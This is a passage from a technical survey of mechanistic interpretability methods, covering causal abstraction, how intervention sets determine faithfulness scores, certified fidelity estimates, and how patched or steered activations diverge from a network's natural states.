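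Limits on the map could also come from the subject matter. Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose allowing only subspaces consistent with known linguistic rules. In one of their examples, an "n" changes to the "ng" sound before a "g". If a model represents this rule, switching off the corresponding feature should restore the plain "n", and switching it on before a "d" should produce the "ng" sound where it doesn't belong. These predictions come from linguistics rather than from a search for high scores. But someone could train a flexible map to produce the same outputs, so the proposal helps only if researchers restrict the map before they see the results.

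### An older argument about rocks

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before anyone tested neural networks this way. If a physical system runs a program whenever we can match its states to the program's states, then almost everything runs almost every program. Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system goes through the steps of every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. His theorem concerns automata without inputs or outputs. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes it alongside John Searle's related thesis that, for any program, any sufficiently complex object has some description under which it runs that program.

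Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r1 to r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. The first step of the four-input map uses the same trick. Once every state has a distinct label, we can group the labels to fit whatever we like.

The usual reply is that the system must behave correctly in situations that did not occur, as well as match the sequence of events that did. If the rock had been in a different state, it would have had to move to the state that the automaton's rule requires. David Chalmers added a further requirement, treating the state of a computation as a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect each other as the components do.

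According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), some philosophers replied that we can match even a complete set of hypothetical behaviours if we may define states as freely as we like, and others have answered them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger argument of the same kind. If the coordinates can be chosen freely, causal abstraction allows every algorithm that fits, even though it seems to meet both of the usual demands: interventions test what would have happened, and each variable has its own coordinates. The theorem is narrower than Putnam's because the network must already give the right answers, but it means the test can't distinguish between different ways of calculating them.

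Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless accept the permissive definition. They argue that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if a map gives perfect control over the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm then predicts what would happen under every intervention that the map defines, and those interventions are modular, so changing one variable leaves the others alone. On this view, the theorem gives a method for controlling a network. They do not accept that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm in this sense explains the network's behaviour.

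They also note that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps very hard to learn, even with reversible neural networks. This is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but in the same experiments Sutter and colleagues found nearly perfect maps for several other algorithms, including on random networks. The difficulty of learning a map would therefore be a weak safeguard.

### Judging a map by what it predicts

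If a map can be valid and still explain nothing, we need another way to recognise a good one. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose judging a map by whether its algorithm helps us predict what the system will do in new situations. Such predictions are useful because researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, care about open-ended tasks, and may want to know what further training will do.

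Their example is a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child does this by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the two judgements, the child should also be able to do it with arrows pointing up and down, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the original explanation was too broad.

The four-input map doesn't support such a prediction. If we add a fifth input, we have to choose a code for its natural state and place eight new mixed codes, and the first four inputs give us no basis for placing them. Sutter and colleagues likewise describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because constructing it requires complete information about the network and its hidden states.

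In their main experiments on indirect objects, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the researchers tested on completely different names, even complex maps failed on the random version of the 410-million-parameter model. On the trained version, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps reasonably well. Unlike the original test, this stricter one therefore separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not, without requiring the maps to be linear.

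Testing a map on held-out examples is not enough by itself. The maps that gave near-perfect scores to both algorithms on the task with three pairs also passed on unseen data, as did those for random equality networks. In these cases, the unseen data came from the same source as the training data. Sutter and colleagues don't know why such complicated maps generalise so well. The test is stricter when the new inputs differ systematically from the training data, but the researcher has to choose how they differ, and a map that transfers to new names might still fail on new sentence structures.

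Another kind of test uses the model's ordinary behaviour. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which researchers located variables with linear maps, then used them to predict whether a model would answer correctly on variants of a task. For example, when the task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers, the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The models tended to answer correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used. A map that contains a table of answers can produce the right output after an intervention, but it doesn't affect what the model does without one.

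## The case for stating the intervention set as part of the claim

A fourth position lets researchers use different rules for different purposes. It treats "faithful" as short for "faithful under these interventions", so a claim that omits the interventions is incomplete. For instance, the algorithm for the hand-built equality network passes every interchange intervention but fails at (0.001, 0). These results seem to conflict only if someone shortens them to "the algorithm is faithful" and "the algorithm is not faithful".

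Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, note that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate. They treat IIA as a special case of approximate abstraction, which requires a measure of similarity between the two models, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the results. Anyone who reports an IIA has therefore chosen a distribution over interventions, whether or not they describe it.

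### Putting the interventions into the score

In Certified Interventional Fidelity, the framework that Asiaee proposes, the researcher first states a distribution over inputs and a distribution over interventions. Each trial draws one of each, applies the intervention to the algorithm and its counterpart to the network, and computes

Z = d(network's output, algorithm's output).

Here d measures discrepancy on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest d is 0 if the outputs agree and 1 if they don't. The risk R is the average of Z over both distributions, and the fidelity is F = 1 − R. With the simplest d, F is the IIA we would get from infinitely many trials.

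Asiaee's main example of an intervention distribution has one parameter, p. The researcher draws a source input, and each of the algorithm's coordinates switches to the source's value with probability p, independently of the others.

We can calculate the effect of p for the first conjunction network, with base and source drawn at random from its four inputs. If neither unit changes, the network runs normally on the base. If both change, it has the complete hidden state of the source. Its answer is right in both cases, so it can fail only when exactly one unit changes. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), and the network then fails in 6 of 32 cases. Therefore

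F = 1 − 2p(1 − p) × 6/32 = 1 − 0.375p(1 − p).

This gives about 0.906 for p = 0.5, 0.966 for p = 0.1 and 0.996 for p = 0.01. The network and the hypothesis are the same each time, and the hypothesis is wrong. The score rises as p falls because fewer trials test the hypothesis. At p = 0.1, 81% of trials change nothing.

In a larger layer, a low p usually means a small disturbance. With 256 coordinates, an average of about 26 are replaced at p = 0.1 and 128 at p = 0.5. An algorithm certified for p = 0.1 therefore predicts the effects of mild mixing but may not predict the effects of heavy mixing.

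### What the certificate guarantees

If the researcher fixes the number of trials n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 trials and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.019. This guarantee no longer holds if the researcher watches the score and stops when it looks good.

Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences. These give an interval after every trial, and with probability at least 95% all of the intervals contain the true value. In the simplest version, the nth interval is wrong with probability at most 6δ/(π²n²), where δ = 0.05. These probabilities add up to δ, so the researcher can look at the results as often as they like. However, the margin is wider, about 0.046 after 5,000 trials.

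A second version is often much tighter. For each candidate value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one coin and bets against m on every trial. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The researcher rejects every m for which the gambler reaches 20 coins, which happens quickly for wrong values when the trials vary little.

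The researcher may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that the estimate still applies to the original distribution. This did not save time in Asiaee's comparison. A sampler that learned from past failures took a median of 118 trials to show that one poor abstraction had a fidelity below 0.70, while ordinary sampling took 88.

### Certified scores for digits and names

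Asiaee tested the framework on a network that classifies handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. The "algorithms" were smaller versions of the network, made by reducing a layer of 512 units. The table gives the estimated fidelity with 256 units left.

| Method | F at p = 0.1 | F at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units using learned maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
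| Keep random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

All three reduced networks pass a threshold of 0.90 at p = 0.1, but none comes close at p = 0.5. A fourth method, which sets the removed units to zero, scored about 0.10 at p = 0.5, roughly the score expected from guessing among ten digits. For the best method at p = 0.1, certifying a fidelity of 0.90 took 64 trials with the betting version and 1,141 with the simpler one.

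The choice of discrepancy measure also mattered more under heavy mixing. For p up to 0.2, three measures gave estimates between 0.94 and 0.99, with overlapping intervals. At p = 0.5, the estimate was 0.674 when comparing only the top answers and 0.578 when comparing the full output probabilities.

A second experiment tested circuits in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. Asiaee restored a circuit's normal activations in a run on an altered prompt and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. Circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads recovered between 0.959 and 0.972 of that preference. The three-head circuit passed a threshold of 0.90 after 110 trials.

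That result is precise, but it doesn't fully explain the task. The three heads copy the name to the output, so restoring them brings back the answer without showing how the model selected it. Asiaee acknowledges that the framework estimates a stated quantity reliably but can't establish that the quantity captures the mechanism.

### How a benchmark fixes the set

Researchers often fix the interventions by choosing pairs of inputs. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give every base input a fixed set of source inputs, called counterfactual inputs, which they argue largely define the task. For example, if the source replaces a name in the sentence with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over a random name, rather than how it produces the right name.

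One of their tasks uses multiple-choice questions. One question states that salmon meat is pink, asks what colour it is, and offers A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (pink). The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option, here the fourth, and then looks up its letter. Suppose we want to know whether a component of the model carries the position, the letter or neither. The table shows the answer we should get after copying the component from each of three sources into a run on this question.

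| Source question | Carries position | Carries letter | Carries neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink is third, letters are still A, B, C, D | C | C | D |
| Pink is still fourth, letters are E, Z, F, L | D | L | D |
| Pink is third, letters are E, Z, F, L | C | F | D |

If we used only the first kind of source, a component that carries the letter would score 100% as a position variable, and a component that does nothing would score 100% if we used only the second kind. The third kind distinguishes these two components from each other and from a real position variable. Mueller and colleagues average over all three kinds, so either wrong component would score about 33%.

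We still can't detect every error with these sources. A component that carries the colour pink would leave the answer at D in every row, so we would need sources with a different colour to distinguish it from one that does nothing.

In Gemma-2 2B, distributed alignment search found a position variable with an IIA of 77% averaged across layers and 93% in the best layer. Copying the full vector gave 44% on average and 77% in the best layer. Mueller and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model separates position from letter. The choice of input pairs also mattered in their addition task, where an apparent carry variable failed on random pairs.

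The intervention set also affects which methods look best. Another part of the benchmark measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, with 0 as the best score. On the name task in GPT-2 small, one search method scored 0.03 when it used activations from counterfactual inputs and 0.29 when it used mean activations. Mueller and colleagues expected such an advantage because the benchmark also uses counterfactual activations to evaluate circuits.

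### Which actions count as interventions

Stating a list of interventions is not enough if people disagree about which actions carry them out. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well. He tries again and leaves A unchanged, and Sofia says this confirms her model.

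No result could have counted against Sofia, because she accepts an action as "setting B" only if the outcome matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular rule, every model that fits the data without interventions also passes every test with interventions. They then show that four plausible requirements lead to the same rule, at least for actions that change the data's distribution:

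1. If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on what else is on the list.
4. An action that creates dependencies absent from the model's graph doesn't count as an intervention.

Suppose an action counts as intervention d. Its effects fit the graph by the fourth requirement, so some intervention d′ in the model predicts exactly those effects. The third requirement lets us add d′ to the list without changing the status of d. The action then also counts as d′ by the first requirement, so d and d′ must predict the same effects by the second. The action therefore counts as d only if the prediction for d was right, which is Sofia's rule.

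Anyone who wants a model to be falsifiable therefore has to give up at least one requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues consider several ways to do this, such as counting only the simplest action that carries out an intervention.

In their cholesterol example, total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. In a simplified model, one extra unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and one extra unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A model fitted to ordinary data predicts that one extra unit of total cholesterol raises the score by 0.5. This is right if we raise each type by half a unit, but wrong if we raise only one of them. We can test the prediction only after specifying which actions count as raising total cholesterol.

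Causal abstraction seems to have the same problem. Its definitions translate interventions on a detailed model into interventions on a simpler one, so we first need to know which actions count as interventions on the detailed model. If we need an even more detailed model to decide this, the same question arises for that model, and so on without end. Jørgensen and colleagues say that neural networks may be an exception. A neural network is literally a causal model with a known graph, and what it means to set an activation seems unambiguous.

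This stops the regress at the level of activations, but it doesn't determine which activations count as setting B1 to 0. That depends on the translation map, and a researcher can choose the map in Sofia's way, by leaving it undefined wherever the algorithm fails or by searching for coordinates in which the algorithm's predictions come true. This is only partly circular, because a partial map must still cover every value that inputs produce, and a learned map can fail on new pairs. So a declaration has to include the map as well as the values and inputs.

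### Choosing a set on which the hypothesis passes

If any intervention set is acceptable once declared, an author can choose one on which the hypothesis passes. For the first conjunction network, we could get an IIA of 100% by keeping only the 24 interventions for which the algorithm predicts False. The claim would be true, but a network that always outputs False would pass the same test.

Authors have many such choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares 18,480 ways of analysing the name task in GPT-2 small, which differ in search objective, ablation method, altered prompts, metric and threshold. It reports a flip rate, which measures how often the conclusion changes between analyses, of about 0.73, or 0.57 if the conclusion leaves out the circuit's size. Since the analyses also differ in how they search for the circuit, these figures don't isolate the effect of the interventions.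 *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varies only the intervention, by changing how much noise it adds to the input, and finds that this changes which components of GPT-2 small appear important.

Better reporting would answer part of the objection. Asiaee recommends stating both distributions and the score, and giving results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong. Reporting the cases where the algorithm predicts a change in the output separately would also help, and in the conjunction network it would expose the failure at any p. Authors can also say what their interventions can't detect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), for example, states that its tests would miss a pathway that requires coordinated changes at several positions in the text.

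Controls help readers judge whether a declared intervention set is too easy. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares an intervention with random disturbances of the same size in the same place. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses random heads and heads from the same layer as controls, and evaluates them on data not used to select the tested heads. Five heads had larger effects than the controls, but the evidence that those effects were task-specific was not robust.

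A narrow claim can still be useful if the author reports how narrow it is. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and found that no single algorithm that computes a partial sum fitted the middle layers well. They let different algorithms apply to different inputs, and assigned the remaining inputs to a model with no intermediate steps, which is trivially faithful. They report IIA together with the number of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm covers. An author can still raise the IIA by dropping difficult inputs, but readers can see the loss of coverage.

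Readers can't tell from a reported intervention set which others the author tried and discarded, so authors also need to commit in advance. They can do this by registering the inputs, interventions, map family and pass mark before seeing any results. Mueller and colleagues go further by keeping a private test set, to which researchers submit finished maps. For the name task, it contains names and objects that aren't in the public data. An author who does try several intervention sets should correct for the number tried. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates when selecting the best circuit or abstraction, and the same correction works for intervention sets. With 20 sets and an overall error of 5%, each would get 0.25%.

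An author can still commit in advance to a set of interventions that is easy to pass. The best protection is to name the rival hypotheses beforehand and include interventions on which they predict different outputs, as the third kind of source does in the multiple-choice task. A pass then rules out the named rivals, though not those that nobody thought of.

The purpose of a claim should determine its intervention set. For a claim about normal behaviour, unfamiliar hidden states can be acceptable if the divergence is harmless. But a claim about steering has to cover the unfamiliar states that steering creates.

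| Claim | Interventions that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The algorithm describes how the network normally gets its answers | Interchange interventions on typical inputs, including pairs that separate the algorithm from its rivals |
| The algorithm will still hold on new inputs | Interchange interventions on systematically different inputs; arbitrary values to find possible failures, followed by a search for inputs that cause them |
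| Steering a variable will have the predicted effect | The planned steering vectors, at the strengths and in the contexts of intended use |

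## Do restricted interventions keep the network in its normal states?

Input-restricted interventions require each copied part to come from an actual run, but the parts can still form a hidden state that no input produces, as in the failed swap in the conjunction network. One argument for these interventions is that they keep the network close to states it reaches in ordinary use, but the restriction doesn't guarantee this. Grant and colleagues call such departures from the natural states "divergence" and prove that copying can cause it unless the natural states have a special shape.

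### Two points in a disc

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. A state (a, b) is then natural exactly when a² + b² ≤ r². The source (r, 0) and the base (0, r) both lie on the edge of the disc. If we copy the first entry from the source into the base, we get (r, r), whose distance from the origin is

√(r² + r²) = r√2,

or about 1.41r. So the patched state lies outside the disc, although both of its entries come from natural states. No single copy can go further, because neither entry of a natural state is ever larger than r.

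This is the worst case. If we draw the base and the source uniformly from the whole disc, only about 9% of patched states land outside it. If we instead use a ball and copy half of the entries, this share rises towards one half as the number of dimensions grows, though most of the states that land outside are only just outside.

Copying is always safe if the natural states fill a square with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues generalise this to any number of dimensions. Let M be the set of natural states, and let I₁ be the set of values that the first entry takes in M, I₂ the set for the second entry, and so on. Call M patch-closed if copying any entries from one member into another always gives a member. Then M is patch-closed exactly when

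M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d,

which means that M contains every combination of the values its entries take separately.

One direction holds because a set that contains every combination also contains every mixture of two members. For the other direction, suppose M is patch-closed, and let (t₁, …, t_d) be any combination in which each tᵢ is a value that entry i takes in M. We start with a member whose first entry is t₁, then copy in the second entry from a member where it is t₂, the third from a member where it is t₃, and so on. Each copy gives another member of M because M is patch-closed, so the final state (t₁, …, t_d) is in M.

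If M is also convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its members, then each I is an interval and M is a box with sides parallel to the axes. A ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box is therefore never patch-closed.

The hand-built networks fit this result. All 9 combinations of halves are natural in the equality network, but only 4 of the 16 combinations of units are natural in the conjunction network.

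An alignment map can change whether restricted interventions keep the network in its normal states, because the theorem applies to whichever coordinates we copy. In the rotated conjunction network, for example, the natural states are the corners of a tilted square. The map sends them to the corners of an upright square, which form a patch-closed set.

### Measured divergence

The theorem does not establish how far patched states are from natural ones in a real model. Asking whether a state is exactly natural doesn't help much either, because Mishra and colleagues proved that even a tiny steering vector almost surely creates activations that no prompt produces.

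Grant and colleagues therefore compared distributions. They collected a sample H of natural vectors at the place of the intervention and a sample Ĥ of intervened vectors, then estimated the earth mover's distance (EMD) between them. This is the smallest average distance that the vectors in one sample would have to move to turn it into the other. Two samples of natural vectors also differ by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

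divergence = EMD(H, Ĥ) − EMD(H, H′),

where H′ is a second natural sample.

They applied this to three methods. The first was mean-difference patching, used to repeat an earlier experiment on how language models track which attribute belongs to which entity. The second replaced a hidden vector with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds the vector from a small number of features. The third was Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

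| Method | Input-restricted? | Model | Intervened vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | No, it adds a difference of averages | Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over all layers | 100 contexts, 4 token positions |
| Sparse autoencoder | No, another network computes the value | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 |
| Boundless DAS | Yes, it copies coordinates from a source run | Alpaca, one layer | 1,000 |

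All three methods produced vectors further from the natural sample than the baseline. Grant and colleagues chart these distances and report several other measures, such as the distance to the nearest natural vector. The Boundless DAS result is the most relevant to the restricted position, because the patched vectors diverged even though their values came from actual runs.

We can't tell from the charts which method diverges most in general, because the models, layers and tasks differ. The choice of measure also matters. For mean-difference patching, layer 10 had the lowest EMD, but Grant and colleagues note that EMD did not always match how different the vectors looked when plotted. The measurements also cover only individual vectors, so even zero divergence would not guarantee that the network's complete state is natural.

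Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, evaluate sparse autoencoders with another measure, the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance was 1.99 between natural activations and those rebuilt by the autoencoder, and 0.22 between two natural samples. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the distances were 6.91 and 2.60.

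Other interventions move the network much less. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies merged language models, reports divergence because Grant and colleagues asked researchers to do so. Its intervention moved the hidden state by 1.5 to 3.6% of the state's length at depth 3 and by 5.3 to 14.3% at depth 25. The shift was 0.06 to 0.13 times the ordinary variation between prompts at depth 3 and at most 0.60 times that variation at depth 25.

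*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* concludes that its steering, patching and noise kept Gemma 3's activations within their natural variability. The cosine similarity between original and altered activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was always above 0.99. This is weak evidence, because activations from different trials already had similarities of about 0.997 or more, so a value just above 0.99 would fall outside the usual range. A comparison with a neighbouring token position is more convincing, because the interventions caused similar shifts at both positions but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption would not easily explain that difference.

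Even a very small shift can matter, however, as the value 0.001 did in the equality network.

### When divergence does no harm

A divergent state is harmless if the rest of the network treats it as it would treat a suitable natural state. The simplest case involves changes that the later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues call the set of such changes the behavioural null-space. Let ψ be the function from hidden states to whatever result we care about, and let X be a set of hidden states. Then

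N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that multiplies the hidden state by the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). The matrix maps the vector v = (1, 1) to zero, since 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0. We can therefore move a hidden state as far from the natural states as we like by adding a multiple of v, and the layer's output will stay the same.

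Whether a change is in the null-space depends on ψ. In the mean-difference example from an earlier section, the second patched class-B state differs from the class-A state (1, 0, 1, 0) by v = (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5), and the network processes the two identically. Adding v to the other class-A state, (0, 1, 1, 0), raises the score from 0.5 to 1, but adding v doesn't change the class of any of the four natural states. So v is in the null-space if ψ is the network's answer, but not if ψ is its score.

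It also depends on X. A change that has no effect in any tested context may have one in a new context, as with the dormant changes described earlier.

Divergence can be harmless even when the change is outside the null-space. Suppose the network uses only the sign of the second entry, but the entry's size normally grows with the first. The natural states are (1, 1), (1, −1), (5, 5) and (5, −5). Copying the second entry from (1, 1) into (5, 5) gives (5, 1), which no input produces. The sign is still positive, so the network continues as it would from (5, 5). The change is outside the null-space because subtracting the same 4 from the second entry of (1, 1) would give (1, −3) and flip the sign. Grant and colleagues argue that divergence of this kind is acceptable if what matters about a variable is which side of a decision boundary it lies on.

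### Harm depends on the claim

Grant and colleagues point out that a researcher who claims to have found *a* pathway that produces some behaviour can tolerate more divergence than one who claims to have found *the* pathway the network uses. They add that a change can alter the parts of a total without altering the total. In the matrix example, adding (1, 1) changes every product in the two sums but leaves both sums the same, so it would mislead someone who wanted to know what an individual connection contributes.

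Another of their examples shows that an input-restricted intervention can support a false claim of this kind. The hidden state has four entries, and the network's answer depends on the sign of

y = h1 − h2 + 0.5·h3 + 0.5·h4.

On every input, h1 and h2 are equal and cancel out, so h3 and h4 determine the answer. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. If we copy only h2 from the source, the state becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = 1 − 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1. The answer now matches the source's, which looks like evidence that h2 determines the answer.

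In normal use, h2 never affects the answer because h1 always cancels h2, but changing h2 can change the answer. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though it could arise where the inputs to a layer vary in only a few directions.

### Distance is a poor guide to harm

Liu and Chen tested whether harmful interventions are the ones that move the network furthest from its natural states. They used the language models in which they had planted hidden pathways, and looked only at interventions that gave the expected answer. They then measured how well distance from natural states identified the interventions that relied on a planted pathway, scoring each distance measure on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

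The distance to the nearest natural vector never scored above 0.62 on either task, and on the pronoun task it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. Scores below 0.5 mean that the false successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

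Grant and colleagues had proposed a more elaborate test based on the null-space:

1. Find the natural states of the intended class that are nearest to the intervened state.
2. Fit a flat surface through them and project the intervened state onto it.
3. Let v be the difference between the intervened state and its projection.
4. Add v to a range of other natural states. If the output changes by more than a set tolerance on any of them, call the divergence harmful.

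They warn that this is only an approximation, especially where dormant changes are possible. In Liu and Chen's tests, its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

*reward-lens* (2026) describes a simpler rule, used in a software library for studying reward models, which score the responses of other models. The library flags an activation as divergent if its Mahalanobis distance from the natural average is above 2. This distance accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. The library then calls the divergence harmful if the patch has at least a tenth of the effect of the original difference.

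Neither threshold seems right. An ordinary sample from a normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions has a Mahalanobis distance of about 32, so without some rescaling the library would flag nearly everything. A patch that correctly changes an important variable should have a large effect, so we can't use the size of the effect to judge whether the patch worked through the normal mechanism.

Checking the later layers worked better. On unmodified models, Liu and Chen used a test that holds later neurons within their normal ranges. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on planted pathways that push individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

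That test found almost no false successes among standard interventions, but it did find possible ones in a variant of DAS. Liu and Chen barred the search from using the main direction of variation in the hidden states and the direction that ordinary DAS had found. In an unmodified Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the restricted search rarely succeeded on subject–verb agreement, and 49 of its 154 successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen call these 49 only candidates for false successes, because nobody knows the model's real mechanism and later layers may compensate when the test restricts a neuron.

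### Training the map to avoid divergence

Grant and colleagues try to prevent divergence by changing how DAS learns its alignment map. Ordinary DAS trains the map only to produce the right output. The counterfactual latent loss that Grant and colleagues use also trains it to produce a hidden state like those that occur naturally with the same variable values.

For each intervention, the researcher works out which values the algorithm's variables should have afterwards, finds all recorded natural states with those values, and averages those states to get a target. In the conjunction network, for example, the failed swap should have made both variables True. Only the input (True, True) gives them those values, so the target is that input's natural state, (0.50, 0.55). The swap produced (0.45, 0.50) instead.

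Let ẑᵢ be the coordinates for variable i in the intervened state, and zᵢ the same coordinates in the target. The loss is

L_CL = Σᵢ (½‖ẑᵢ − zᵢ‖² − ½ cos(ẑᵢ, zᵢ)).

The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training minimises L_DAS + ε·L_CL, where L_DAS is the usual loss and ε sets the weight of the new loss, L_CL.

This loss is lower when each variable's coordinates depend only on that variable. If B2's coordinates were larger whenever B1 was 1, copying them from a run with B1 = 0 would not produce the target. Without such dependence, the natural states contain every combination of the variables' coordinates that the inputs allow, which brings them closer to the patch-closed case.

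Grant and colleagues tested the counterfactual latent loss on artificial hidden states with two meaningful entries, one with two possible values and the other with five, plus noise and irrelevant entries. They trained a small classifier to tell the ten combinations apart, then trained maps for it. With the ordinary loss, the EMD along the meaningful dimensions was 0.032 and the IIA was 0.997. With the counterfactual latent loss, the EMD fell to 0.007 and the IIA was 0.9988. In an earlier version with 64 irrelevant entries, the EMD fell by less, from 0.043 to 0.024, and the IIA fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.977.

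Maps with less divergence also transferred better. Grant and colleagues divided eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, trained maps on one group and tested them on the other. Maps trained with the new loss did better than those trained on behaviour alone. A regression over 30 trained maps gave roughly

IIA = 0.989 − 0.342 × EMD,

with R² = 0.73, so EMD accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA. This doesn't establish that divergence caused the poorer transfer. The 30 maps came from three different training losses, which may affect transfer in other ways, and the residuals are so skewed that a few poor maps may have had a large influence on the line.

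Grant and colleagues report that the loss also reduced divergence for Boundless DAS on the task of judging whether a price lies within a range. Few examples in the dataset had the combination of values needed for a suitable target, so they had to generate a new text for each intervention. If no input has that combination, there is no natural state to use as a target. The target may also be unnatural because it is an average.

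Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the loss only in a narrow set of simple settings, and that it reduces all divergence along the relevant dimensions, whether harmful or not. They have no reliable way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. Still, they think a large enough set of test interventions will be adequate for many practical projects.

Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activations in the layers after the intervention. They tested this in GPT-2 small on the pronoun task, with planted pathways that push individual neurons out of range. The penalty lowered the success rate of interventions from 94–98% to 87–89%. It also lowered the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%.

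The penalty did not help much when the search was also barred from the directions that carry the genuine signal. Fewer interventions succeeded, but 92 to 100% of those that did still went through planted pathways. The penalty can steer a search towards the normal mechanism if the search can find it, but success under the penalty doesn't prove that the intervention used that mechanism.

### Moving a state back afterwards

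Researchers can also correct a divergent state after creating it. For example, Grant and colleagues propose projecting the state onto the convex hull of the intended class, which is the set of all weighted averages of that class's natural states.

Their own mean-difference example exposes a problem with this. Both patched states project onto (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network puts in class B although it lies midway between the two class-A states. The rest of the hull belongs to class A. Its other states have the form (t, 1 − t, 1, 0), with t between 0 and 1, and their score is positive, equal to 0.5t − 0.25 when t is above 0.5 and 0.5 − t when t is below 0.5.

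The convex hull of a class's natural states can contain states that no input produces, including one that the network assigns to a different class. Projection onto the hull brings a state back to the natural ones only if the natural states form a convex set, such as a disc. If they form a ring, the hull also includes the empty middle.

Such shapes occur in language models. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and found that the seven averages lay in order around a loop. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 points along each of two paths from one day's average to another's. One path was a straight line, which lies within the convex hull. The other followed a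 smooth curve fitted through all seven averages.

The model's probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not adjacent along the straight line. The tasks also covered months, letters and ages, and in some of them, near the middle of the line, unrelated words became more likely than any of the relevant answers. Distances along the curve also matched the differences between the model's output distributions better than straight-line distances did. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 for distances along the curve and 0.36 for straight-line distances.

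*The Shape of Beliefs* found a similar advantage for curved paths when steering numerical predictions. In both cases, the researchers knew the order of the concepts and could fit a curve to them, which is harder for a variable whose structure nobody knows.

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates images by gradually removing noise, on one billion activations from a language model, so they didn't have to choose a shape in advance. To correct a steered activation, they mixed it with random noise in equal parts and had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should resemble a natural activation but keep most of the intended meaning. On several steering tasks, this gave more fluent text for the same strength of steering, as judged by another language model.

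The correction is only approximate. When the diffusion model for the 8-billion-parameter Llama generated activations from pure noise, their Fréchet distance from natural ones was 5.93, well above the 2.60 between natural samples. The diffusion model also handles one token at a time, so it can't check whether a vector fits with those for the other tokens in the text.

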